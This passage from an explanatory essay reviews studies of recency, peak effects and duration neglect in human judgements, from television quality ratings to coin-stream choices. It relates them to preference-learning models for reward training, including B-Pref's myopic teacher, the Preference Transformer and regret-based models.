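Aldridge suggests that the recency effect occurs because working memory is short, but there may be another explanation. *Instantaneous and Overall Judgements for Time-Varying Speech Quality* (2001) also reports a recency effect. Its listeners took about 10 seconds to react to a large, sudden drop in quality, but about 30 seconds to react to an improvement. If television viewers are equally slow to respond to improvements, the effect of a fault at the start of a 30-second clip has time to wear off, while the effect of one at the end does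 not. Some of the recency effect would then already be present in the moment ratings, before viewers had to remember anything.

Brief picture faults differ in length and severity, and an engineer may have to choose between making a fault shorter and making it milder. Hands and Avons (2001) studied such faults in *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality* and report both effects. If viewers largely ignore how long a fault lasts, the engineer should usually make it milder, even if it then lasts longer.

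Hamberg and de Ridder, in *Time-varying Image Quality*, tried to predict overall ratings from moment ratings. Their viewers rated a three-minute video continuously and gave overall ratings to stretches of it lasting 10, 30, 60 and 180 seconds. Their model links the two kinds of rating by giving older moments exponentially less weight, as in the discounted sum, and by using an average that gives strong faults extra weight.

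Squaring each fault's severity before averaging is a simple illustration of the second part. Severities of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, 1, 1, 5 both add up to 8, but their average squares are 4 and 7, so the run with one severe fault comes out worse. Like the fading-memory model of Lim and colleagues, this model can produce something close to the peak-end pattern.

Viewers of a bad television picture are partly judging their own annoyance. Paying them for accuracy would also make little sense, because picture quality in these tests means what viewers think of the picture.

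### Rating a salesperson's half-year

In *Evaluating Dynamic Performance* (Reb and Cropanzano, 2007), 64 business students played a regional supervisor and rated salespeople from −100 (worst performance) to +100 (best). For each salesperson, they saw 26 weekly figures comparing the revenue that person had brought in with the company's long-term average for the job. These figures could be added up to give a definite total.

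The researchers varied the average and the trend separately. A salesperson's weekly sales averaged $1,800 below the company's norm, at the norm, or $1,800 above it. At each average, sales could stay flat, or rise or fall by $150 a week. They could also fall by $300 a week for half the period and then recover (a U shape), or do the reverse. Some students saw graphs and others saw tables of numbers.

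| Average weekly sales | Deteriorating | Inverted U | Flat | U shape | Improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 below the norm | −73 | −59 | −58 | −45 | −27 |
| At the norm | −13 | 4 | −6 | 15 | 29 |
| $1,800 above the norm | 35 | 51 | 71 | 66 | 73 |

These ratings are averages over the two formats. (The row labels for graphs in the published table contradict the paper's text, and the figures here follow the text.)

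On average, students rated improving salespeople 42 points above deteriorating ones with the same total sales. Selling an extra $1,800 a week raised ratings by about 56 points, so improving instead of deteriorating had roughly the same effect as selling another $1,350 a week. Even so, average sales accounted for 58% of the variation in ratings and trend for only 5%. Those shares depend on the range of averages the researchers chose, but the students clearly weren't ignoring the total.

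Reb and Cropanzano didn't test the peak-end rule directly, but their averages allow a rough test. In the bottom row, leaving out the random variation from week to week, the flat salesperson's peak and end are both $1,800 above the norm. The deteriorating one starts at $3,675 above and finishes at $75 below, so his peak-end average is also $1,800. The rule predicts equal ratings, but the students rated the flat salesperson 36 points higher. In the top row, the rule predicts a tie between the flat and improving salespeople, but the students rated the improving one 31 points higher. The random variation could explain some of these gaps, but probably not most.

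A recency rule does better. It predicts that the improving pattern will come first, followed by the U shape, flat, inverted U and deteriorating patterns. The overall averages follow that order (25, 12, 2, −1 and −17), although single rows fit it less well. The inverted U did better than Reb and Cropanzano expected, and they suspect that its very high middle weeks helped, which would be a kind of peak effect.

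An improving salesperson necessarily ends on good weeks, so the experiment can't show whether the students gave the later weeks extra weight or rewarded improvement itself. It also can't show whether duration mattered, because every record covered 26 weeks.

The format also mattered. The gap between improving and deteriorating salespeople was 51 points with graphs and 33 with tables, and students who saw graphs gave much less weight to differences in average sales. With graphs, an improving salesperson got a higher rating, on average, than a deteriorating one who had brought in $1,800 a week more, or $46,800 over the half-year. This never happened with tables. Liersch and McKenzie found that bar charts could help people take in a total, so whether pictures help judgement depends on what they make easy to see. Reb and Cropanzano suggest that readers of a table could count the minus signs.

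The students took part for course credit and weren't paid for accuracy. Their ratings weren't very stable. Five salespeople appeared twice, and the two ratings of each had an average correlation of .66.

### When recent performance deserves more weight

The students' ratings could be defended if they were thinking about the future, because a salesperson whose revenue has climbed for six months will probably do better next month than one whose revenue has fallen. Reb and Cropanzano tried to prevent this by telling the students to rate past performance, giving them a separate promotion task for predicting future performance, and putting a reminder in large red letters at the top of the screen. They admit that some students may have extrapolated anyway.

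The students may also have been judging the person behind the figures. Reb and Greguras (2010), in *Understanding Performance Ratings*, tested the prediction that average performance and trend both affect how able and hard-working a person seems. Someone who thinks improvement shows effort might rate an improving person's past performance higher without forecasting anything.

How much extra weight a forecaster should give to recent weeks depends on where the ups and downs come from. Suppose each week's result is the person's true level plus some luck, and the true level also drifts at random from week to week. A standard result in forecasting is that, after enough weeks, the best estimate comes from correcting the old one by a fixed share $K$ of the latest surprise:

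$$m_t = m_{t-1} + K\,(x_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad \frac{K^2}{1-K} = \frac{\text{variance of the weekly drift}}{\text{variance of the luck}}$$

Here $x_t$ is this week's result and $m_t$ is the new estimate. If the drift has half the variance of the luck, $K$ is exactly one half. The latest week then gets half the weight, the week before a quarter, the one before that an eighth, and so on. This is the discounted sum again, with $\gamma = 1 - K$ and the weights rescaled to add up to one.

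If the true level of performance never drifts, the best forecast is the plain average of all the weeks. Giving recent weeks more weight makes sense only when performance really changes and the judge has to predict what comes next, rather than evaluate what has already happened.

The salespeople's records had real trends, so a student who favoured the later weeks would have made a better forecast than one who weighted all the weeks equally, but she would still have answered the question in red letters poorly. Reb and Cropanzano say that average performance is the right basis for a bonus that rewards past work, while the trend helps predict future work.

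### Coins that nobody sees again

Vestergaard and Schultz (2020), in *Retrospective Valuation of Experienced Outcome Encoded in Distinct Reward Representations*, used a task in which people judged past outcomes without having to predict future ones. They tested 28 young men and excluded one who moved too much in the brain scanner. On each trial, a man watched two streams of gold coins of different sizes, at nearly three coins a second, then chose which stream he wanted. One stream went from small coins to large ones and the other from large to small. The researchers made the shorter stream by removing up to four coins from the longer one, so the longer was always worth at least as much.

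The chosen coins went into the man's pot, and at the end the researchers paid him according to four trials picked at random. An auction beforehand had measured how much he valued coins of each size. He never saw the chosen stream again, so he had no future experience to predict or look forward to, and his only reason to prefer one stream was its total value.

Suppose the falling stream is 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, worth 18 in total, and the rising one is 2, 2, 6, 6, worth 16. The discounted sum with $\gamma = 0.8$ is 10.4 for the falling stream and 13.1 for the rising one, so someone who judges by it picks the rising stream and loses 2. Someone who judges by the peak-end average makes the same mistake, because the averages are 4 and 6.

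Many of the men made this mistake. Vestergaard and Schultz fitted each man's choices with a "leaky integrator", a running version of the discounted sum that loses a little of its value as each coin arrives. They describe the leak by a time constant, which is longer when older coins keep more of their weight. They put the dividing line between good and poor choosers at 25 seconds. With that time constant, the first of 17 coins still has about 80% of its weight when the last one appears. For the man whose integrator leaked fastest, with a time constant of 2.3 seconds, it has about 9%.

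Seventeen men fell below the line and chose the less valuable stream 27% of the time. The other ten did so 11% of the time, which Vestergaard and Schultz attribute to misjudging streams of nearly equal value. Seven of those ten showed no leak, so a plain sum fit their choices best. Recency was therefore common, but about a quarter of the men didn't show it. The dividing line is arbitrary, though they report that other ways of grouping the men gave similar brain results.

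Duration strongly affected the men's choices. In practice trials with flat streams of different lengths, they chose the longer stream 81% of the time. Two flat streams have the same peak, end and mean, so those three rules predict indifference, while the discounted sum correctly predicts a preference for the longer one. When both streams had the same number of coins, the men chose the rising one 63% of the time, a weaker preference than the one for length.

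Kahneman's objection to the experiments with unpleasant sounds applies here too, since these men watched many streams of different lengths. They also knew that every extra coin was worth money. The 81% therefore doesn't show that people count duration when they judge one film or one medical procedure. But most of the same men gave extra weight to later coins, which shows that recency and duration neglect are separate.

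Vestergaard and Schultz (2015), in *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes*, had found similar results with an earlier version of the task. The 61 men they tested systematically preferred rising streams to better ones that fell. Which stream the men saw first made no systematic difference, so the recency effect operated within each stream and didn't favour the second stream for being fresher in memory.

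The men may have forgotten the early coins, or they may have remembered them and disliked the decline. In the 2020 brain scans, activity in the amygdala at the end of a stream tracked the stream's total value, while activity in the anterior insula tracked the penalty that the man's choices put on a falling stream. The penalty signal was stronger in men who chose poorly, and the total-value signal was stronger in men who chose well. This suggests that the total was still available in the brain, but the evidence is correlational, comes from 27 people, and relies on totals and penalties calculated from the researchers' model. The researchers also accept that the choices can't distinguish a dislike of decline from a liking for growth.

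Each large coin might also have looked bigger after a small one. Vestergaard and Schultz checked the auction bids and found that earlier coins had almost no effect on what the men offered for the current one, which makes this illusion less likely. The check isn't conclusive, because the men had up to five seconds to bid on each coin in the auction, while a new coin arrived every third of a second in the streams.

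When the researchers asked the men how they had chosen, most said they had sorted the coins into two or three sizes and counted the large ones. Some had noticed that the large coins came early in some streams and late in others, and said they tried not to let this affect them. Counting large coins is a sensible shortcut, and if the men had counted correctly, it would have given the same answer whatever order the coins came in.

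### Keeping or replacing an allocator

In an announcement from the University of Cambridge (2020), Vestergaard applies the result to elections. He thinks that politicians exploit our attraction to final moments by trying to look strong towards the end of their time in office, and that voters who are swayed by this may re-elect somebody unfit. His coin experiment can't establish that, because voters are choosing who will govern next, and a government's last year could well be a better guide to that than its first.

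Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012), in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, built a game in which recent payments shouldn't count more than earlier ones. An "allocator", standing in for the politician, makes a series of payments to the participant, who then decides whether to keep or replace it. The choice is about the future, as in an election, but the researchers told participants to weight all the payments equally and rewarded them for doing so. Equal weights also give the best forecast of future payments if the allocator's true average payment stays the same.

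Participants still gave recent payments too much weight in some conditions. In the first of three experiments, they did so when they learned about the coming decision shortly before making it rather than well in advance. In the third, rhetoric that drew attention to recent performance had a similar effect. Neither the timing of the news nor the rhetoric changed what participants could infer about the allocator from the payments, so neither should have affected someone who was forecasting sensibly.

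| Task | Separated from the total | Accuracy paid? | Could sensible forecasting explain the recency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television pictures | The position of a fault | No | Unlikely, since the clip is over, but the design doesn't exclude it |
| Sales records | Trend, but not the peak or the end alone | No | Yes, despite the instructions |
| Coin streams | Trend and duration | Yes | No, because the coins never come back |
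| Allocators | Recent against overall payments | Yes | No, because equal weights are the right rule |

The coin and allocator experiments are the best evidence that recency persists when people have a reason to get the total right. But participants weren't only watching, because their own money was at stake. In their second experiment, Huber and colleagues found that the result of an unrelated lottery affected whether people kept their allocator, so people's own luck influenced how they judged someone else's performance. Someone paid a fixed fee to compare clips of a robot has less at stake in what the robot does, so she may avoid that mistake, but she also has less reason to add up the robot's performance carefully.

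Early notice should help a person who labels clips, because she knows before the first one starts that she will have to compare it with another. A participant who knows from the start that a decision is coming can keep a rough tally as the payments arrive, but one who finds out late has to rely on memory, and the recent payments are the easiest to recall. The men watching coins also knew they would have to compare, yet most of them still favoured the stream that ended well, perhaps because the coins came too fast for anyone to keep a tally.

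## Two preference models that weight moments unequally

A model of preference labels can weight the moments of a clip unequally, by when they come or by what happens in them. The simulated "myopic" teacher in *B-Pref* (Lee et al., 2021) uses only timing. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) uses a neural network to compute the weights from the whole clip. Later researchers have mostly used the myopic teacher as a stress test and *Preference Transformer* as a baseline.

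### The myopic teacher

*B-Pref* replaces the human labeller with a program that already knows the true reward for every step. In the error-free version, the program adds up the rewards in each segment and always picks the segment with the larger total. The myopic version always picks the segment with the larger discounted sum:

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t), \qquad \gamma = 0.9$$

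Here $H$ is the number of steps in the segment.

Losing a tenth of the weight with each step back sounds mild, but seven steps before the end the weight has already more than halved. Segments in the benchmark's walking tasks have 50 steps, so the weights add up to

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{49} = \frac{1 - 0.9^{50}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 9.95$$

The last 10 steps contribute about 6.51 of the total, or 65%. The first 25 steps contribute about 0.67, or 7%. With equal weights, the shares would be 20% and 50%.

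Lee and colleagues did not fit the value of 0.9 to human data, and they accept that perhaps none of their simulated teachers matches real behaviour exactly.

A $\gamma$ of 0.9 looks too extreme for people. Kim and colleagues showed their labellers 100 steps in three seconds, which makes the time constant about 0.3 seconds. In Vestergaard and Schultz's coin experiment, the man whose running total leaked fastest had a time constant of 2.3 seconds, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.987 at Kim and colleagues' speed. With that value, the last 10 of 50 steps would carry only 26% of the weight and the first 25 would carry 42%. Watching coins is a different task from watching a robot, so 0.987 isn't an estimate for labellers either.

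### What myopic labels do to training

Lee and colleagues present their results as graphs. In the text, they say the algorithms often did badly when the teacher chose noisily or got a random 10% of its labels wrong, but they don't single out the myopic teacher as harmful.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, later reported results for three algorithms: PEBBLE, one of the two that *B-Pref* tested; MRN, a later variant of PEBBLE; and RIME, their own method for handling bad labels. The table shows the average and standard deviation over five runs.

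| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (total reward) | Error-free | 877 ± 44 | 914 ± 52 | 959 ± 3 |
| | Myopic | 763 ± 166 | 882 ± 20 | 952 ± 2 |
| Quadruped (total reward) | Error-free | 620 ± 194 | 683 ± 182 | 678 ± 33 |
| | Myopic | 623 ± 200 | 526 ± 234 | 688 ± 131 |
| Button press (% success) | Error-free | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| | Myopic | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
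| Hammer (% success) | Error-free | 37 ± 45 | 67 ± 40 | 56 ± 27 |
| | Myopic | 48 ± 40 | 42 ± 34 | 71 ± 39 |

Myopic labels gave worse results in six of the twelve comparisons, better results in four and the same results in two. The only difference that clearly exceeds the variation between runs is RIME's 7-point drop from 959 on the walker. Random mistakes do far more damage; flipping 30% of the labels cut PEBBLE's success at pressing the button to 22%.

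Giving later moments more weight does little harm here. One likely reason is that an agent that walks well at the end of a short segment has usually walked well throughout, so the discounted sum and the plain sum tend to rank segments the same way. The algorithms also take segments from all over the agent's behaviour, so a movement that comes early in one segment comes late in another, and much of the recency effect should average out. It might not if every segment ended at the same point in a task, such as when a robot arm puts down a cup.

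Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, used the same formula with even lower values of $\gamma$ (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7). At 0.3, the last step has 70% of the weight, so the simulated judge is practically comparing two still frames. Their method gives each label its own correction to the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. A penalty keeps most corrections at zero, so the reward model can treat a few labels as mistakes instead of changing its rewards to fit them. Agents trained this way outperformed those trained in the standard way on all three simulated robots, with every kind of noise.

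This makes sense for occasional mistakes, but it is an odd way to describe recency, because a judge who gives endings too much weight does so in every pair. The method's theoretical guarantee is strongest when only a small share of the labels need correcting. RIME has a similar problem because it ignores labels that conflict with what the reward model has learned so far, and reverses a label if the model gave the judge's choice a probability below one in a thousand. It could therefore discard honest answers from a person who consistently cares about endings.

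Cheng and colleagues also collected labels from five students with no background in robotics, who compared clips of a one-legged robot attempting backflips. Nearly 40% of the answers disagreed with a reward formula that experts had written. The experiment doesn't show how many of these disagreements came from extra attention to the ending. Cheng and colleagues say the gap between the noise in real labels and the noise in labels from *B-Pref*'s simulated teachers needs more study.

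### How the Preference Transformer scores a clip

Kim and colleagues took their motivation partly from psychology. They cite a 2000 chapter by Kahneman for the claim that people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments. They also mention an eye-tracking study in which video-game players reacted more slowly, and moved their eyes more, in situations that could bring a large reward or penalty.

Their model drops two assumptions of the partial return. The reward for a step can depend on everything that has happened so far in the segment, and the steps don't have to count equally:

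$$S(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t(\sigma)\; \hat r_t(\sigma_{1:t})$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends only on $\sigma_{1:t}$, the segment up to step $t$, but the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment, including later steps. For example, a leg movement could get a lower reward if the robot has already fallen on its back, and a stumble could get a lower weight if a much worse fall follows. The score replaces the partial return in the Bradley-Terry model.

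The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, in which each element of a sequence can draw on the others. Its last layer gives every step a reward and two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. For each step $i$, the layer compares that step's query with the keys of all $H$ steps. A function called softmax turns the results into positive shares $a_{i1}, \dots, a_{iH}$ that add up to one. The weight of step $t$ is the average share it receives:

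$$w_t = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} a_{it}$$

These weights also add up to one:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \sum_{t=1}^{H} a_{it} = \frac{1}{H} \times H = 1$$

The score is therefore a weighted average of the rewards, so a clip's length alone doesn't change it. Fredrickson and Kahneman used the same arithmetic to explain duration neglect when they compared memories to photographs. The Preference Transformer ignores length because its designers chose an averaging layer. It didn't learn this from people's labels, since every clip they used had 100 steps and length never varied.

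Unequal weights can also produce the plain sum again, with length counting in full. Each reward can depend on the past, so $\hat r_t$ could be a running total of everything good so far, and the last step could get all the weight.

### Recency, peaks and length

A fixed discount gives more weight to late steps but not to intense ones. A crash 40 steps before the end has a weight of $0.9^{40}$, or about 0.015, so it would have to be 68 times as bad as a crash on the last step to affect the score equally. A crash also gets the same weight as an uneventful step in the same position.

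The Preference Transformer can come as close as it likes to the peak-end average. Take a segment with rewards 1, 3, 6 and 2. Suppose steps one and two give their whole share to the third step, which is the peak, and steps three and four give theirs to the last. The weights are then 0, 0, ½ and ½, and the score is (6 + 2) / 2 = 4. (Softmax never gives a share of exactly zero, so a real network would only get very close.)

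It can also imitate the myopic teacher, because the network has access to each step's position. If the softmax input rises by about 0.105 from each step to the next, each step gets nine-tenths of the next step's share.

| Pattern in the labels | Fixed discount | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every step, in clips of equal length | Yes, with γ = 1 | Yes |
| Recency | Yes | Yes |
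| Extra weight on the peak, wherever it falls | No | Yes |
| Average of the peak and the end | No | Yes, very nearly |
| Little effect of length | Yes, once clips are long enough | Yes, by default |

The last row shows that the discounted sum nearly ignores duration as well as favoring recent moments, although the coin experiment showed that recency and duration neglect can occur separately. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the weights can never add up to more than 10. They reach 9.95 after 50 steps, so doubling a steady clip of that length raises its score by only half a percent. A slower discount would make length matter more. Lee and colleagues never compared segments of different lengths, so this had no effect on their results.

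### Do the results support the peak-end rule?

Kim and colleagues tested their model on simulated robots. They labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips for each dataset themselves, trained a reward model on the labels, and trained an agent on the model's rewards. They compared the Preference Transformer with the standard model and with an older kind of network whose rewards depend on earlier moments but are all weighted equally. They then repeated the experiments with error-free labels from a script, which picks the clip with the higher unweighted sum of the task's own rewards.

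The maze and walking-robot scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and expert behaviour gets 100. The robot-arm scores are success rates.

| Task | Labels | Standard model | Past-dependent rewards, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Human | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| | Scripted | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Walking and hopping | Human | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| | Scripted | 80 | 86 | 80 |
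| Robot arm | Human | 73 | 69 | 75 |
| | Scripted | 77 | 73 | 78 |

With human labels, the Preference Transformer had the best average score on all three kinds of task. That is good evidence that it is a useful reward model, but it doesn't show that people follow the peak-end rule. The scores measure how well the agents performed, not how well the model predicted new labels. Better predictions wouldn't show that people follow the rule either, because a network that can represent nearly any way of weighting moments will fit whichever one people use.

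The scripted labels contain no peak effect or recency, yet with them the Preference Transformer still scored about twice as high as the standard model in the maze. Most of its lead there therefore can't come from the way people weight moments. Kim and colleagues think it learns more helpful rewards by using the past.

The result on the walking and hopping tasks looks more promising, because the lead over the standard model appears only with human labels. But more than four-fifths of that lead comes from one of the four datasets, where the standard model averaged 12 with a standard deviation of 30 across eight runs.

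Kim and colleagues also plotted the weights over time for two clips from the maze, one successful and one failed. The weights jumped when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. This looks like sensitivity to remarkable moments, but the labelling instructions may explain part of it. Under those instructions, labellers had to mark a clip down if the robot fell or headed away from the goal, even if it finished closer to the goal than the other robot. The network could have learned to emphasise falls because labellers were following this rule. A turn towards the goal also isn't obviously a peak, since it matters mainly for where the robot is about to go.

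In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) had already pointed out a further difficulty. An early event might change how someone feels about the steps that follow, or she might judge each step on its own as it happens and give the event too much weight only when she looks back. They place the peak-end rule in the second case, and imagine a holiday-planning agent that has to learn from star ratings with such biases. They say the two cases pose the same mathematical problem, so a model that fits the ratings needn't show which one is true.

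The difference matters for training because Kim and colleagues use the weights only to explain the labels, then train the agent on the rewards $\hat r_t$ alone. Ideally, the weights would account for the labeller's overreaction to a crash and leave a fair reward for each step. But a label depends on each step's weight multiplied by its reward, and nothing guarantees that the network separates the two correctly.

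### How later work changed the weighting

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) uses the Preference Transformer as a baseline, with two algorithms for training the agent. One algorithm did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, while the other did about equally well with both. The paper treats this as further evidence that the two kinds of label aren't interchangeable. That is probably right, but the difference between the algorithms suggests that the choice of algorithm also matters.

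Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *PEARL*, kept the weighted sum but changed the rewards inside it. They wanted to reuse labels from one robot task in another, which produces many wrong labels. Their network therefore gives each step a bell curve of possible rewards instead of a single number. The curve's spread represents uncertainty about the reward, but it doesn't address how people weight moments.

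A more recent alternative uses no learned weights. Assmus and colleagues score a segment by a discounted sum of its rewards up to the last step, plus an end-state value that also accounts for the final action. Their discount shrinks *later* rewards, the opposite of what the myopic teacher does, so the ending matters because of what it leads to. In their example, an evaluator prefers a robot moving towards its goal to one moving away, even if both are equally far from the goal on average. The myopic teacher would usually make the same choice, because the approaching robot finishes closer to the goal, so we can't tell from such a label whether the evaluator remembered the last moments best or was thinking ahead.

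## The delivery-task labels: why an ending may count for good reasons

Knox and colleagues compare two clips. In the first, a speeding car is about to hit a wall when the clip ends. In the second, a car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The partial return is higher for the first clip, because only the second car has hit anything so far. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would prefer the second. That preference doesn't require a poor memory, because readers can see what is about to happen to each car.

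They tested this idea with labels for a simple driving game. Because they had set the rewards themselves, they could calculate exactly what each model of preference predicted.

### Three moves of a delivery van

The game takes place on a map of ten by ten cells. A van moves one cell at a time, and each move costs $1 on ordinary road or $2 on brick. A cell can also hold a coin, which adds $1, or a roadblock, which costs another $1. The game ends when the van reaches the destination, which earns $50, or hits a sheep, which loses $50.

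Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Their instructions were to make as much money as possible in the game. They learned the rules by driving the van on practice maps, then drove it twice on the map used for the labels. The game's dollars were imaginary, and everyone received a flat $5.

Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long. They could answer left, right, "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. Of the 143 people who took part, the researchers excluded 58 who did poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 labels.

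To choose the pairs, the researchers listed every possible three-move segment and paired each with every other, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. They sampled from these to cover a wide range of differences, and deliberately included many pairs on which the two models of preference disagreed.

A smaller second round added pairs in which the van reached the destination or a sheep, sometimes after fewer moves. This round was added only to help the partial-return model, which had learned from the first round to drive worse than a random driver. When both segments contain the same number of ordinary moves, adding $2 to the reward for every move doesn't change the difference between their totals. The labels for such pairs are therefore consistent with a move costing $1 or earning $1, and if moves earn money, the van gets the highest total by never arriving.

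### Scoring a segment by regret

The rival model needs the value of a state, written $V^*(s)$, which is the most money the van could still make from there by driving perfectly. When moves have no element of chance, the *regret* of a segment is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where $R(\sigma)$ is the partial return. Regret is the amount by which the three moves have reduced the best total the van could have made. Perfect driving has a regret of zero, and lower is better. Regret takes the place of the partial return in the Bradley-Terry formula, with the sign reversed.

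Suppose the van starts six cells from the destination on a straight, ordinary road. Its best route costs $1 for each of the first five moves and earns $50 on the sixth, so its starting value is 45. In segment A it drives forward three times, and in segment B it drives forward, back and forward again.

| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each move | −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Partial return | −3 | −3 |
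| Value of the start state | 45 | 45 |
| Cells left to the destination | 3 | 5 |
| Value of the end state | 48 | 46 |
| Regret | 0 | 2 |

The rewards are identical, so the sum, the mean, the peak-end average and the discounted sum all predict indifference. The regret model predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time.

This apparent effect of the ending doesn't require unequal weights. Regret can also be calculated one move at a time. In segment B, the two forward moves each have a regret of 0 and the backward move has a regret of 2. A labeller who judged each move as a decision and added up her judgements with equal weights would get the same totals as one who looked only at the money earned and the start and end states, because the values of the states in between cancel out.

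### How much the van's position counted

To see whether position mattered separately from the money earned, Knox and colleagues looked within groups of pairs that had the same difference in partial return. Two groups had enough varied labels for a test, one with a difference of $1 and the other with a difference of $2. In both, the change in state value from start to end correlated with people's choices at .3 or higher (*p* < .0001). The correlation is modest, and the *p*-value is probably too low if the test treated the labels as independent, because each person gave about 36 of them. Still, partial return can't explain the correlation, because the difference in partial return was the same for every pair in a group.

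The researchers also compared how well the models predicted labels they hadn't been fitted to. The last model in the table had freely fitted weights, which are shown relative to the weight on partial return.

| Model | Start-state value | Partial return | End-state value | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | – | – | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.620 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.573 |
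| Fitted weights | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.548 |

The regret model improved on guessing by about 1.6 times as much as partial return did. The size of that advantage partly reflects the choice of so many pairs on which the models disagreed, so it might be smaller on ordinary pairs. None of the models predicted individual answers well. A model would get a loss of 0.548 if it gave the person's actual choice a probability of 58% every time. (Answers of "same" hold every model back, because each one costs at least 0.693.)

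In the fitted weights, a dollar that the van could still earn counted for almost as much as a dollar it had already earned or lost on screen. The value of the start state counted for only about half as much. This might be a recency effect, since the start is the oldest part of a segment, or people may find it easier to see where the van ended up than to work out how well it could have done. For the example above, these weights predict that 65% of people would choose segment A, which seems more realistic than 88%.

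### Memory or judgement?

A labeller may choose the segment with the better ending because she remembers the ending best. Or she may be judging the agent's situation at the end, which can be as sensible as using recent sales to forecast future ones.

If the labeller gives the ending extra weight because of how she remembers the clip, an engineer should correct for it, because she has undervalued what happened earlier. But if she is judging the agent's position, the same correction would discard useful information about what she wants. Treating the labels as plain sums of reward isn't safe either. To explain a preference for segment A, the partial-return model has to give the van extra reward for being near the destination, and an agent trained on that reward might collect a lot of it by staying there.

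Memory is an unlikely explanation for these labels. Three moves are easy to remember. Even with the myopic teacher's discount of 0.9, the last move's share of the weight would rise only from 33% to 37%. Most moves also cost $1, so remembering some better than others would often not change the total.

Memory could still play a part if people react to something other than money. Someone who feels pleased whenever the van gets closer and remembers the last move best would also tend to favour good endings. The researchers collected no moment ratings, so they can't rule this out. The argument from length is also much weaker for Kim and colleagues' clips, which lasted 100 steps.

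A follow-up study gives better evidence that people were judging the van's position. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught ten people to calculate each segment's partial return, or "score so far", and then asked them which path had the highest. The end state influenced their answers much less than it influenced the untrained group's. People can evidently add up three moves when they try to, so forgetting the rest of the segment probably wasn't why untrained labellers favoured the ending.

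The researchers taught another ten people to use the "biggest possible final score", which adds the end-state value to the partial return. Both groups then rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for the score so far and 6.3 for the biggest possible final score. In a second version, new participants learned the rule in the delivery game and then labelled a spaceship game. Their averages were 4.8 and 6.6, a statistically significant difference. The groups are tiny, but people seem to endorse counting the end state when they think about it. By contrast, one student in the cold-water experiment thought his choice made little sense once he had compared the durations.

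### Has the finding held up?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the change in state value also influenced the labels in all their control groups, where nobody tried to change how people chose. They judged this by eye from plots. The largest control group may not be new evidence, because it appears to be the original data. It has 1,793 labels from 50 people, 42 in one round and 8 in another, and the original data also came from 50 people.

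The clearly new control groups for the delivery game had only nine or ten people each, but they are still useful. Both segments in a pair started from the same cell, so a difference in the change in state value could come only from the end state. Most of the segments also consisted of random moves, so the researchers weren't picking pairs to make the models' predictions differ.

Nine people answered a different question, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should have directed them to the money earned on screen. Their answers moved slightly towards partial return, but the change in state value still seemed to matter. This is modest support from a team that overlaps with the original one and used the same game.

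### What if people don't know what a position is worth?

The regret model assumes that people can recognise perfect driving. Knox and colleagues accept that this is less true of people with less expertise, and they designed the map so that bad moves were obvious but the best move was often hard to find. The regret model still fitted better than partial return. But the participants had practised on that map, and the researchers had excluded those who misunderstood the rules. Someone labelling clips of an unfamiliar robot may have a much vaguer idea of what it could achieve.

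Assmus and colleagues object that people may not know the best way to behave. They assume that a labeller estimates how the agent she is watching will do if it carries on as before. In segment B, she might expect the van to keep going forward, back and forward. It would then need 13 more moves to cover the last five cells and would finish with $38, while a perfect driver starting from the same cell would finish with $46. The two accounts can therefore value the same ending differently.

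False beliefs cause a more serious problem. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A labeller wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, next to the treasure, so she prefers a segment in which the robot heads left. If a learning system uses the real map and interprets her choice as if she knew that map too, it will infer that she wants the robot on the left.

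Their solution is to score each segment by its partial return plus the labeller's own estimate of what will follow:

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = R(\sigma) + \hat V(s_{\text{end}})$$

The system learns both parts from her labels. It can then keep the rewards, which represent her goals, and discard $\hat V$, which represents her beliefs. A chess fan, for example, may prefer clips in which a player captures the queen only because she thinks the capture will help that player win. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if the labeller prefers one segment to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. It also works if she judges by partial return alone, because $\hat V$ can then be zero everywhere.

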